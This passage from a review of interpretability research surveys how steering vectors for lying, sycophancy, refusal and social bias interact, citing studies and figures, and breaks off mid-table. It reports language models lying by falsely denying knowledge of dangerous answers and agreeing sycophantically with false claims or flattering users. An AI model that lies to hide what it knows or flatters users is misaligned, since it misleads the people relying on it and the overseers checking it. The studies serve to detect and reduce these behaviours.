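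A vector that represents "true" in the late layers of an honest model could thus represent "false" in a lying one, and adding a fixed multiple of it to the activations might have opposite effects in the two. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives related evidence by comparing truth probes trained only on cases where the model was instructed to give the true answer with probes trained on a mixture of situations. In all four model families, the two kinds of probe were similar in shallow layers and diverged in deeper ones. Researchers who extract a truth direction only from prompts that request the true answer may be measuring compliance as well as truth.

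A direction that detects deception may not steer it. In *Rift* (2026), the difference between lying and honest activations detected lies with an AUROC of 0.93. Adding this difference to the activations of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model, did not make it lie coherently. Subtracting it when the model was lying did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts, though that is too few to rule out an effect.

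The sharpest test of whether honesty directions are confused with refusal comes from *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). It uses a dataset in which a model is asked only whether it knows the answer to a dangerous question. If the model knows the answer but says "I do not know the answer", it is lying, and the lie works like a refusal. Llama 3.3 70B told 139 lies on this dataset, of which 125 were denials of this kind.

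Al Zami and colleagues first tried a published honesty direction, made by having the model play honest and deceptive characters and taking the difference between the average activations. At one layer its AUROC was 0.148, so it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Adding characters who hide what they know improved the score, but a direction built from those characters alone flagged nearly every "I do not know" as deceptive, whether or not it was true. To remove the effect of wording, the researchers compared 78 lies with 112 honest denials that used the same sentence. The role-play directions did no better than random ones on this comparison at Llama's middle layer.

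They had more success with a direction for knowledge. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, attached the same scripted denials to all of them, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. Since the wording of the denials was identical, the difference came from the questions. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. Steering against the deceptive characters' direction could suppress honest admissions of ignorance along with false claims of it. If Son and colleagues are right about the shared component, it could also weaken safety refusals.

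## Sycophancy and honest agreement

A useful correction for sycophancy reduces a model's agreement with false claims and leaves its agreement with true ones intact. A model that disagreed with everything its users said would not be sycophantic, but it would also reject true claims. Two studies reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether steering can make this correction. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, each of which could be steered with little effect on the other. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports that a vector meant to reduce sycophancy also made a model less likely to agree with established facts.

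### Three behaviours in one dataset

Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled each answer by comparing it with the user's claim and with the truth. Agreeing with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with one who says it is 6 is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right. The data also include answers that disagree with the user.

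The questions covered simple arithmetic and eight sets of basic facts, such as which country a city is in. To exclude honest mistakes, the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when the prompt left out the user's opinion. It had to be right in at least 80% of 50 samples and give the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely one. The researchers added praise to some answers and neutral remarks, such as "That's a passable question", to others, so that the praise direction would not simply detect any comment about the user. The prompts introduced the user as, for example, a mathematics professor, so praise for subtracting 12 from 18 would be undeserved.

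For each behaviour, they took activations at the end of each answer and computed the difference in means between the answers that showed the behaviour and all the others.

### How the directions separate with depth

In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the two directions partly realigned from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both of them at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

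Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured a cosine of 0.785 between two difference-in-means directions related to sycophancy, but withdrew the measurement after finding that randomly shuffled labels gave cosines of 0.6 to 0.9. The cosine of 0.99 in early layers is therefore weak evidence by itself that sycophantic and genuine agreement share a direction there. Classification errors are stronger evidence. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the directions distinguished agreement from disagreement almost perfectly, but they mislabelled 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine and 51% of genuine ones as sycophantic. In late layers, these errors fell to 7% and 6%.

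The low cosine in the middle layers does not imply that the two kinds of agreement have nothing in common. Suppose the model adds a vector A to the activation when its answer agrees with the user and a vector T when its answer is true, and that A and T are orthogonal. If all four combinations are equally common, subtracting the average of the other answers gives

sycophantic agreement: ⅔(A − T)

genuine agreement: ⅔(A + T)

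The cosine between these directions is

(|A|² − |T|²) / (|A|² + |T|²)

The cosine is close to 1 when the truth signal is weak and 0 when the two signals are equally strong. A cosine of 0.07 corresponds to a truth signal 93% as long as the agreement signal. The observed pattern could therefore come from a single agreement signal present from the early layers and a single truth signal that grows stronger later. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. Measuring the cosine between the sycophantic agreement direction and a truth direction would help settle this.

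### Steering one behaviour at a time

Vennemeyer and colleagues next added each direction to the activations, one layer at a time. The table gives the average percentage-point change across layers in the targeted behaviour and in whichever other behaviour changed most (the side effect). A layer counts as selective if the targeted behaviour changed by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as the side effect, with side effects below 1 point counted as 1.

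| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in target | Largest side effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3 4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
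| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

Steering remained selective in Qwen3 30B when they first projected the directions for the other two behaviours out of the vector.

The starting rates limit how strongly these results support separate control over the two kinds of agreement. The unsteered models agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, because the researchers had kept only questions the models could answer. They therefore steered sycophantic agreement only upward and genuine agreement only downward. A single vector for general agreement could have produced the same pattern. Steering upward along it would make a model accept false claims with little change in its agreement with true ones, which was already near its maximum. Steering downward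 would make the model reject true claims, while its agreement with false ones could barely fall because it was already near zero.

A harder test based on TruthfulQA is more informative because both agreement rates could rise or fall. Before steering, Qwen3 30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of answers and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with misinformation to 45.3% and agreement with true claims only to 6.0%. Steering toward genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims to 9.1% and agreement with misinformation only to 50.7%. A single general agreement vector would not produce both results. Vennemeyer and colleagues report selectivity ratios of 4.5 and 2.9 for the two directions. However, the effects are small, and genuine agreement could not fall far from 6.2%. In relative terms, steering against sycophancy removed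 9% of the sycophantic agreement and 3% of the genuine agreement.

They also tested conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false belief. Adding the sycophantic agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine agreement vector. The number of times the model changed its position barely distinguishes the two vectors, rising by 0.14 with the sycophantic vector and 0.10 with the genuine one.

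The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is more consistent, although the praise test was artificial. The model completed "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier rated how flattering the adjective was. If the separation holds in ordinary answers, a model that stops agreeing with false claims may still flatter its users. A follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), found excessive praise in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's answers and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet's rate was 41.9% on moral questions and 0.3% on chemistry. Praise counted as excessive relative to the user's contribution and expected ability, so a vector that reduced all praise equally would also remove reasonable encouragement, such as praise for a young child's correct sum.

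### The dual-stance test

Buchan presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of 25 topics, in separate conversations, 20 times each. The prompt asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and to answer YES or NO before explaining its view. The model agreed almost every time both that cats are better pets than dogs and that dogs are better pets than cats, which is sycophantic. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books. A test that presented only the first claim would misclassify this stable preference for books as sycophancy.

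The model was sycophantic on seven topics, agreeing with both sides at an average rate of 93%. Buchan built a difference-in-means vector at layer 8 that pointed from agreement to disagreement. Adding twice this vector cut agreement on those topics by 89%. It also cut agreement with correct statements by 20% across six well-established facts, including that the Earth is round and that vaccines do not cause autism. Agreement fell by 14% across the five facts the model had accepted most often.

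The vector therefore captured agreement in general, though it affected sycophantic agreement much more. A one-sided test using only the claim that the Earth is flat would have missed the damage, because the model already rejected that claim.

The loss of correct agreement also depended on the prompt's wording. In another test, at half the steering strength, agreement with three correct facts fell by 3% under casual wording, by 7% when the prompt called the model an expert, and by 30% under neutral wording. Buchan suggests that the casual setting partly protects factual agreement. The vector did the most damage under neutral wording, where the model was least sycophantic to begin with, agreeing with both sides of an opinion only 5% of the time. But each figure rests on three facts with ten trials each, so a 30% drop is about nine lost agreements, and one unusual fact could explain much of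 the difference.

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3 32B against sycophancy and asked it about eight true and eight false claims. An AI grader found the correct fact in all 16 answers, as it did without steering. The test is too small to rule out damage of the size Buchan found. If steering removed 14% of correct agreement at random, the model would still accept all eight true claims about 30% of the time. The grader also checked only for the correct fact, so an answer could pass even if it opened by disagreeing with the user.

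The same study found that, on average, vectors for critical roles such as Skeptic and Judge were 68% as effective as a purpose-built vector at reducing sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as effective in Qwen. Their cosine similarities with the purpose-built vector were below 0.17. Engineers may therefore have several ways to reduce sycophancy, one of which could do less damage than the others. However, part of the effect in Qwen may be general disturbance, since random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy on average.

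### Readable but not writable

Buchan also asked whether the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently. Activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied subspaces with a similarity of 0.15, compared with 0.32 for subspaces from random splits of the same data. The steering vector overlapped about equally with both subspaces. Buchan concludes that the distinction can be read from the residual stream, but that this vector cannot target one kind of agreement without the other.

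These figures are weaker evidence for distinct subspaces than they appear. Buchan recorded activations before the model began to answer, so repeated trials of the same prompt should give identical activations. The factual group contains only six prompts, so it cannot define the ten dimensions used in the comparison. The random splits put copies of the same prompts in both groups, which makes their subspaces similar for reasons unrelated to sycophancy.

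Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, give a clearer example of a difference that probes can detect but whose removal barely changes the model's output. They prompted Gemma 2 9B to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Probes distinguished these three modes perfectly from layer 14 onward, but removing the directions specific to a mode changed the output by less than 7%. The modes also shared a dominant direction and most of their attention heads.

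Buchan suggests that the distinction between sycophancy and honest agreement may exist in a few attention heads and become diluted when their outputs are added to the residual stream. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering selected heads reduces sycophancy. In Gemma 3, these heads attended mostly to the later part of the conversation, where the user disagrees with the model's answer. To support Buchan's suggestion, steering these heads would also have to preserve agreement with correct claims.

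### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies measured different behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues define sycophantic agreement as repeating a false claim even though the model can answer correctly. Llama 3 8B almost never did this with Buchan's well-established facts, and six of the seven topics on which it was sycophantic were matters of taste. Buchan's comparison of sycophantic and honest agreement is therefore also largely a comparison of opinions and facts. The model may have kept agreeing with facts because it had stronger grounds for those answers.

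The vectors also came from different contrasts. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement with a set of answers that included genuine agreement, so their vector captures part of the difference between sycophantic and genuine agreement. Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement, a contrast that does not separate the two kinds of agreement. In the two-signal example, reversing Vennemeyer's direction gives a push along T − A. When the user is right, the push toward truth counteracts the push away from agreement. Buchan's vector contains −A without the offsetting T. It may also contain some −T, because the model mostly agreed with true facts and disagreed with false ones.

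Differences in layer and token position may also matter. Buchan steered at layer 8 of Llama 3's 32 layers, possibly before the model had separated the two kinds of agreement, while selective steering in Qwen3 30B first appeared around layer 20. But steering later didn't solve the problem, since Buchan found the same lack of specificity at layer 16 and almost no effect at layer 24. Buchan also took activations from before the answer, while Vennemeyer and colleagues took theirs from completed answers, where the activation may reflect the false statement just written more than the decision to defer.

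The studies also judge success differently. Buchan treats any loss of correct agreement as a failure of specificity, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues use a three-to-one threshold. Buchan's vector would exceed that threshold, since it reduced sycophantic agreement by about five times as many percentage points as correct agreement. Both results can be true because an intervention can affect its target much more than a related behaviour and still do unacceptable damage. A direct comparison would apply both vectors to the same facts and opinions in the same model.

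### Giving in and accepting correction

A model also needs to change its answer when it is wrong. In Lee's experiments, the user responded to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", without giving a reason. Steering Qwen3 4B toward keeping its answer reduced the share of correct answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Overall accuracy did not change.

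The two behaviours may be less closely linked when the model has room to reason. Without steering, Qwen3 4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers with replies of up to 96 tokens and 43.2% with replies of up to 1,024. The share of right answers it abandoned rose much less, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Lee also trained a probe to distinguish wrong answers that the model would keep from those it would correct. The probe helped predict which right answers the model would abandon only when replies were short. The steering test allowed no reasoning before the final answer, so it does not show whether steering would still suppress correction in a longer reply. Buchan's prompt also asked for a verdict before the explanation, which may have made the two kinds of agreement harder to separate.

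Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off when the user supplied real evidence. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers under unsupported pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this reduced the rate of giving in to such pressure by 32.9 points, but it also reduced the rate of correcting wrong answers in response to evidence by 49 to 54 points. Training the model both to keep correct answers under pressure and to correct wrong ones given evidence avoided the loss on this dataset, but the trade-off remained in other combinations of model and dataset.

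Ma and colleagues also found that the two behaviours depended on many of the same neurons and attention heads, and that their steering directions were positively aligned. Making the directions orthogonal before steering gave only modest gains, which varied by model. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) ran two still smaller tests of the basic approach and found no usable linear direction for giving in to pushback.

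### A possible link with refusal

Buchan suggests that steering against sycophancy may reduce correct agreement because the steering vector overlaps with the refusal direction, so pushing a model toward disagreement would also partly activate refusal. Li and colleagues found that steering toward sycophancy generally made jailbreaks more successful, which fits this idea because steering away from sycophancy should then strengthen refusal.

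Buchan did not test this explanation. Agreement rates excluded answers not classifiable as YES or NO, so the lost agreements were mostly rejections of true statements rather than refusals to discuss them. Refusal could still be involved, because refusal vectors may also make words such as "no" more likely. A test would measure the cosine between Buchan's vector and the refusal direction, project the refusal direction out, and check whether correct agreement recovers. Until then, general disagreement is the simpler explanation, because the vector was built from it.

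### Circuits that carry a push

Even if the sycophancy and refusal directions have a low cosine similarity, steering sycophancy could affect refusal if steering along either direction acts through the same components. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) traced how steering for each trait acts through circuits in Qwen 2.5 7B, which are sets of connections between attention blocks, MLPs and the residual stream. For each trait, they looked for one circuit that produces the activation's coordinate along the trait vector and another that carries the effect of steering that coordinate to the output.

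Steering against refusal and steering against sycophancy both worked through small circuits. Steering against refusal reduced the refusal rate from 98% to 3%. When the steering could act only through 8,000 selected connections, about 4% of those available after the steering layer, the rate still fell to 9%. Blocking those connections restored it to 98%. Steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 80 to 39 out of 100, and 2,998 connections, again about 4%, reproduced this effect. Random circuits of similar size reproduced almost none of either effect.

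These figures do not show whether the two circuits share components. The researchers traced the traits separately, starting the refusal push at layer 15 and the sycophancy push at layer 20, and did not report how many connections the circuits share. They could test this by sending each push through the other trait's circuit.

The circuit that carries a steering vector's effect also may not be the one the model normally uses. A vector added at layer 20 skips the earlier computation that would usually produce that state, and it changes the activation along only one direction, whereas an instruction to be sycophantic changes many. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared the model's activations when it was instructed to be sycophantic and when it was instructed not to be. Replacing only the coordinate along the sycophancy vector with its non-sycophantic value removed 30% of the shift that the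 sycophantic instruction caused in the model's preferred answer. Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 49%, and replacing the whole activation removed 81%. A circuit running from the instruction to the output needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce 77% of the effect. This count is not directly comparable with the smaller circuit's 2,998 connections, because the larger circuit spans the whole model, but sycophancy clearly involves more than the steering vector captures.

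Refusal fitted a single direction better. The researchers disabled connections that produce the refusal coordinate, then restored only that coordinate. This recovered 94% of the lost refusal signal. The test is somewhat biased toward this result, because the researchers had chosen the connections for their effect on that coordinate. Refusals that arise in other ways might not recover.

If the steering circuits for refusal and sycophancy overlapped, an engineer who added both vectors could expect their effects to interact. The overlap would not show that the unsteered model relies on the same components for both traits, or that fine-tuning one trait must change the other.

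## Fairness, truthfulness and privacy

The phrase "bias direction" covers two kinds of vector. An attribute direction separates text about one social group from text about another, such as men from women. A stereotype direction separates answers that fit a stereotype from answers that do not. Developers want to suppress stereotypes, but a model needs attribute directions to follow ordinary text, so the side effects of steering may depend on which kind of direction an engineer changes.

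### Stereotype vectors and refusal

Lu and Rimsky (2024), in *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, built stereotype directions for gender, race and religion in Llama 2 7B Chat. They took examples from StereoSet, a dataset that pairs stereotyped sentences with sentences that contradict the stereotype, and used GPT-4 to generate more gender examples. They turned the pairs into two-option questions, used contrastive activation addition to compute the directions, and added each direction at layer 10 while the model completed sentences such as "The woman worked as a".

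They expected steering with the stereotype vectors to produce more biased answers, but the model refused and called the prompts offensive, even at much higher strengths. The unsteered model had already refused the race and religion prompts, so steering changed the response only on the two gender prompts. Subtracting a refusal vector at the same time produced some biased answers. Subtracting the refusal vector alone produced generic answers, such as "doctor, lawyer, or engineer", so the stereotype vectors did contribute to the bias.

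Every stereotype vector had a negative cosine with the refusal vector, so adding one should have made refusal less likely. Perhaps adding it also moved the activations toward prejudiced content, which triggered refusal in later layers. The choice of refusal vector may also matter. Lu and Rimsky computed theirs from contrasting answers, and a biased answer is a form of compliance. A refusal direction computed from harmful and harmless requests might have a positive cosine with the same stereotype vectors. In the nine-trait experiment, which used a direction of that kind, steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased false refusals in Qwen 2.5, a newer model.

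The stereotype vectors also resembled one another. The cosine between gender and race was about 0.8 in the chat model. It was lower in the base model, the version before chat training, and tended to fall in later layers. The other two pairs showed the same pattern. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part of length s and a specific part of length g, all at right angles. The cosine is then

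s² / (s² + g²)

and a value of 0.8 means that the shared part is twice as long as each specific part. Lu and Rimsky suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people prefer, leads it to group different biases together as things to refuse.

The paper does not test what the shared part represents. The shared part could be prejudice in general, or any answer that training discouraged. The question format may also contribute, but it would not alone explain the difference between the models, because the base model received the same questions. The behavioural evidence for a shared direction is limited. With the race vector added and refusal subtracted, the model described a Muslim man as a terrorist, but the paper prints only one answer per prompt.

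### Steering one bias and measuring others

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured side effects more systematically, steering 29 sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on general knowledge held up reasonably well for all 29 features between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

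Some features affected more than their labels suggested, even within the safe range. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. An anti-abortion feature increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.

These results are weaker evidence of interference than they appear. Anthropic labelled each feature by the texts that activate it, which may not match what the feature does when it is turned up. The "gender bias awareness" feature may therefore not control gender bias specifically. In a preliminary comparison, ordinary prompts about abortion and immigration also had side effects comparable to those of steering. The coupling between the two subjects may come from political views that occur together in the training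 data rather than from the steering method. The study measured behaviour and did not trace the internal cause.

Two other features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, generally lowered all nine bias scores on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. At a strength of 5, the second feature cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% with no loss of accuracy. BBQ may exaggerate how specific these effects are to bias, because half of its questions lack the information needed to answer them. In one example, a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old had a meeting, and the model has to say who forgot it. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, so making the model more cautious in general would also lower its bias score.

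The same concern applies to *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025), which used a separate vector for each of eight biases in Mistral 7B. The vectors raised average BBQ accuracy from 52.1% to 65.0% but lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 50.7% to 46.8%. In one example, steering changed the model's answer from a named suspect to "Can't answer". Scoring the answerable and unanswerable questions separately would show how much of the gain comes from abstaining. The religion vector improved the BBQ score by 6.8 points but worsened the StereoSet score by 4.1. Siddique and colleagues leave the effect of each vector on the other biases to future work.

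Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, measured such cross-effects in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They compared a debiasing prompt, an edit to the weights and two forms of directional ablation. For ablation, they took differences such as "He is" minus "She is" and found the main direction among them. They removed it either from the second-to-last layer or from the last five. The main score was

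coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

where S is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence to its opposite, and coherence is the percentage in which it prefers a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of 160 experiments, while scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of 480 measurements. Chand and colleagues attribute this to entangled representations of race, gender, religion and profession but did not test that explanation.

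General damage could explain much of the result. If S falls from 60 to 55 while coherence falls from 90 to 78, the score drops from 72 to 70.2 even though stereotyping has decreased. The choice of target made almost no difference to the profession score, which fell by an average of 3.20 points when race was targeted and 3.16 when profession was. The ablation methods reduced the targeted stereotyping in only 35% and 42.5% of runs, and a random disturbance might do as well. These low rates are less surprising given that the "He is" minus "She is" vector is an attribute direction. The researchers also computed the vector at the final layer but removed it at earlier ones, where the same attribute may lie along a different direction.

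*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) tests the distinction between attributes and stereotypes more directly. It reports that intervening on internal features chosen by their estimated effect on the output cut gender and race bias by 6–34%, while the model could still recognise demographic information in names. The stereotype was therefore at least partly separable from the attribute. But the same selection method increased education bias by 75.5%, so a method that reduces one bias may worsen another. Choosing features by correlation instead reduced education bias by 30.7%.

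### Removing an attribute or making the model notice it

If race and gender should not affect a decision, an engineer can try to remove them from the activations. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports success with this approach in hiring decisions. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. Neutralising the race and gender directions reduced the differences to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%, with little loss of performance. The directions came from a simple synthetic dataset but still worked on the realistic prompts.

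In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a case that called for the opposite intervention. They asked Llama 3 70B to match the words "black" and "white" with positive or negative words, with guilt or innocence, and with weapons or harmless objects. Safety and preference training increased how often the model paired "black" with the negative option from 64.1% to 91.4%. The same training reduced how often the model agreed with such associations when asked directly, from 49.6% to 8.1%.

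They suspected that the trained model read the two words as colours, so nothing triggered its safeguards against racism. To test this in Llama 3 8B, they copied the activations for "black" and "white" into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the trained model, the copied activations favoured "colour" over "race" by 0.188, measured as a difference in probability shifts. In the base model, the difference was close to zero (−0.022). They then replaced the activations for the two words in the matching task with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". This lowered the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%, and it worked best in early layers.

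This experiment tested an internal cause as well as measuring a trade-off. A model that reads "black" as a colour may associate it with guilt because of colour symbolism, so the 91.4% figure may overstate racial bias. When Sun and colleagues used names associated with race instead of the two words, the figure was 38.5%. Some of the improvement from replacing activations could also come from disrupting the model, since random answers would score 50%.

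The hiring and word-matching results are compatible. A hiring decision does not require the candidate's race, but a safeguard against racist answers may depend on recognising that race is involved. Removing information about race could therefore improve hiring decisions while weakening the safeguard.

Removing an attribute can also fail to change behaviour as intended. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) ablated the gender direction in Qwen3 32B while the model recommended films. The measured internal difference between genders fell from 0.001 to 0.00014, but the difference in recommendations rose from 0.359 to 0.764. The internal difference was already tiny before the ablation, so the bias in the recommendations probably came from something the measure did not capture.

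Fairness also poses a problem for activation addition that refusal does not. Apple's *DSO*, on reducing bias in models that process images and text, points out that fairness requires equal outcomes across groups, which are hard to achieve with current steering methods. Suppose the log-odds of an answer favour men by 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts. A fixed shift of −2 removes the bias from the second prompt, but leaves a bias of 1 toward men in the third and creates a bias of 1 toward women in the first. Setting the relevant coordinate to a neutral value avoids this if that coordinate accounts for all of the bias, which may be why neutralising worked well in hiring.

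*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that steering reduced dialect bias in six recent models, with no evidence of harm to unrelated abilities. One measure of the bias fell by 7–21%, so most of it remained. The researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each model to balance reducing bias against preserving language ability. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) also chooses the strength by testing a range of values, because stronger steering improves fairness but lowers accuracy. As with Anthropic's safe range, engineers still have to find the right strength by trial.

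### What preference training changed

Training can also shift several traits at once. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained Llama 7B and three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples of answers that people preferred for being helpful or harmless. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to imitate the preferred answers, then trained them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with one of two standard algorithms. The table gives the average change across the models and algorithms.

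| Measure | How the researchers scored it | Change | Stage with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | "Yes" when asked whether it agrees with a stereotype | +150% | First |
| Truthfulness | Correct choice on TruthfulQA | −25% | First |
| Ethics | Recognises that a wrong action is wrong | +31% | Both contributed |
| Privacy leakage | Reveals information that the user called private | +12% | Second |
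| Toxicity | Highest toxicity among five continuations | Negligible | None |

The stereotyping and ethics results may both have changed because the models became more inclined to agree with users, which the researchers suggest was an effect of training for helpfulness. All 983 actions in the ethics test were wrong, so "Yes, this is wrong" was always correct. A model that became more likely to say "Yes" would look both more ethical and more prejudiced. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test, and statements that contradict stereotypes to the bias test, would separate agreement from moral judgement and prejudice. The privacy result may also reflect compliance, because the user first tells the model a phone number and calls it private, then asks for it.

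The researchers looked for the cause in the training data using influence functions, which estimate how giving more weight to one training example would change the model's loss on a test. The examples with high influence scores mostly matched human intuition about which data would do harm. This method can identify training examples to remove, but it does not show whether the traits share directions or components. The experiment therefore establishes only that the trait scores changed together under one kind of training.

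The increase in stereotyping did not recur in Llama 3 70B, where Sun and colleagues found that training reduced explicit agreement with racial stereotypes. The two studies used different tests and training data, so the older result probably reflects its dataset more than preference training in general.

### Fairness against privacy

In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 1,000 good answers to questions about privacy, then measured how often the models responded appropriately to requests involving privacy or unfair treatment. The models got better on privacy but worse on fairness. The researchers proposed that some of the same neurons serve both traits, so training one disrupts the other.

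Their remedy, called SPIN, sets the shared neurons to zero without any training. The "neurons" are in fact single weights, and SPIN scores the importance of each weight w on a dataset as

average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

where L is the model's loss on the dataset's answers. The product estimates how much the loss would change if w became zero. SPIN selects the highest-scoring weights for fairness and for privacy, keeps those that appear on both lists, and discards any that also rank high for general ability. It selects very few. In Mistral 7B, it zeroed about 30 of the 58.7 million weights in each MLP.

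The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses, with fairness before the slash and privacy after it. Fine-tuning here means updating all the weights.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on privacy | Fine-tuned on both | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 66.8 / 74.1 | 36.5 / 82.7 | 54.2 / 79.0 | 75.0 / 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 / 66.4 | 52.9 / 78.1 | 55.7 / 77.9 | 63.4 / 71.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 55.0 / 37.6 | 45.1 / 49.0 | 40.5 / 53.0 | 57.8 / 44.1 |
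| Llama 2 7B | 73.9 / 75.0 | not given | 54.8 / 67.6 | 77.5 / 84.3 |

SPIN improved both traits in every model, with almost no change in general ability. Zeroing randomly chosen weights did not reliably improve both, so the improvement depends on which weights are zeroed.

The explanation for the original conflict is less convincing. Fairness fell in all four models even when half the training examples were good answers about fairness, and in Vicuna, adding those examples made the drop larger. Llama 2 got worse on both traits. A simpler explanation is that this fine-tuning weakened the models' safety training in general, while the privacy examples offset the loss for privacy in three of the four models. Qian and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on privacy made Qwen2, Mistral and Vicuna respond worse to requests for toxic content, which fits this explanation. Fine-tuning on fairness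 alone, or on unrelated harmless data, would help distinguish the two explanations.

SPIN improves the original model, but this does not show that the selected weights caused the damage during fine-tuning. A stronger test would be to freeze those weights, fine-tune on privacy, and check whether fairness still falls. Another would be to zero equally important weights that serve only one of the traits.

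SPIN may also work partly by increasing refusal. After the intervention, Qwen2 used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often, and a refusal counts as an appropriate answer to many of the test questions. The importance score ignores the sign of a weight's effect, so it does not separate weights that support good answers from weights that oppose them. SPIN also worked when the researchers selected weights using bad answers. If it removes weights that suppress refusal, scores for both traits would rise without the traits becoming more independent.

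Qian and colleagues also report, as evidence of decoupling, that SPIN reduced a measure of statistical dependence between activations on fairness questions and activations on privacy questions. This reduction is hard to interpret because the measure requires paired samples, and there is no natural way to pair fairness questions with privacy questions. The location of the effect is clearer, since in Qwen2 zeroing the selected weights in the attention blocks had almost no effect on either trait, whereas zeroing those in the MLPs did have an effect. Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, attributed the conflict between truthfulness and refusal to attention heads, so a method that protects one part of the network may not prevent both conflicts.

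## One intervention measured on nine safety properties

Most steering experiments measure one or two side effects, usually ones the researchers already suspected. In *SteeringControl* (2025), Siu, Crispino and colleagues introduced a benchmark for steering a model toward one goal and testing it on many others. They later expanded it into *SteeringSafety*, which uses 18 datasets and three main models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). Because every vector goes through the same tests, the results help show whether a side effect comes from the traits or from the vector.

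### Targets, tests and methods

Siu and colleagues steered each model to reduce one of five behaviors at a time: refusal, implicit bias, explicit bias, intrinsic hallucination and extrinsic hallucination. After each intervention they ran all the tests in the table.

| Property | What the test measures | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Answers to harmful requests | 858 |
| Implicit bias | Stereotyped answers on BBQ | 1,000 |
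| Explicit bias | Agreement with toxic statements about a group | 900 |
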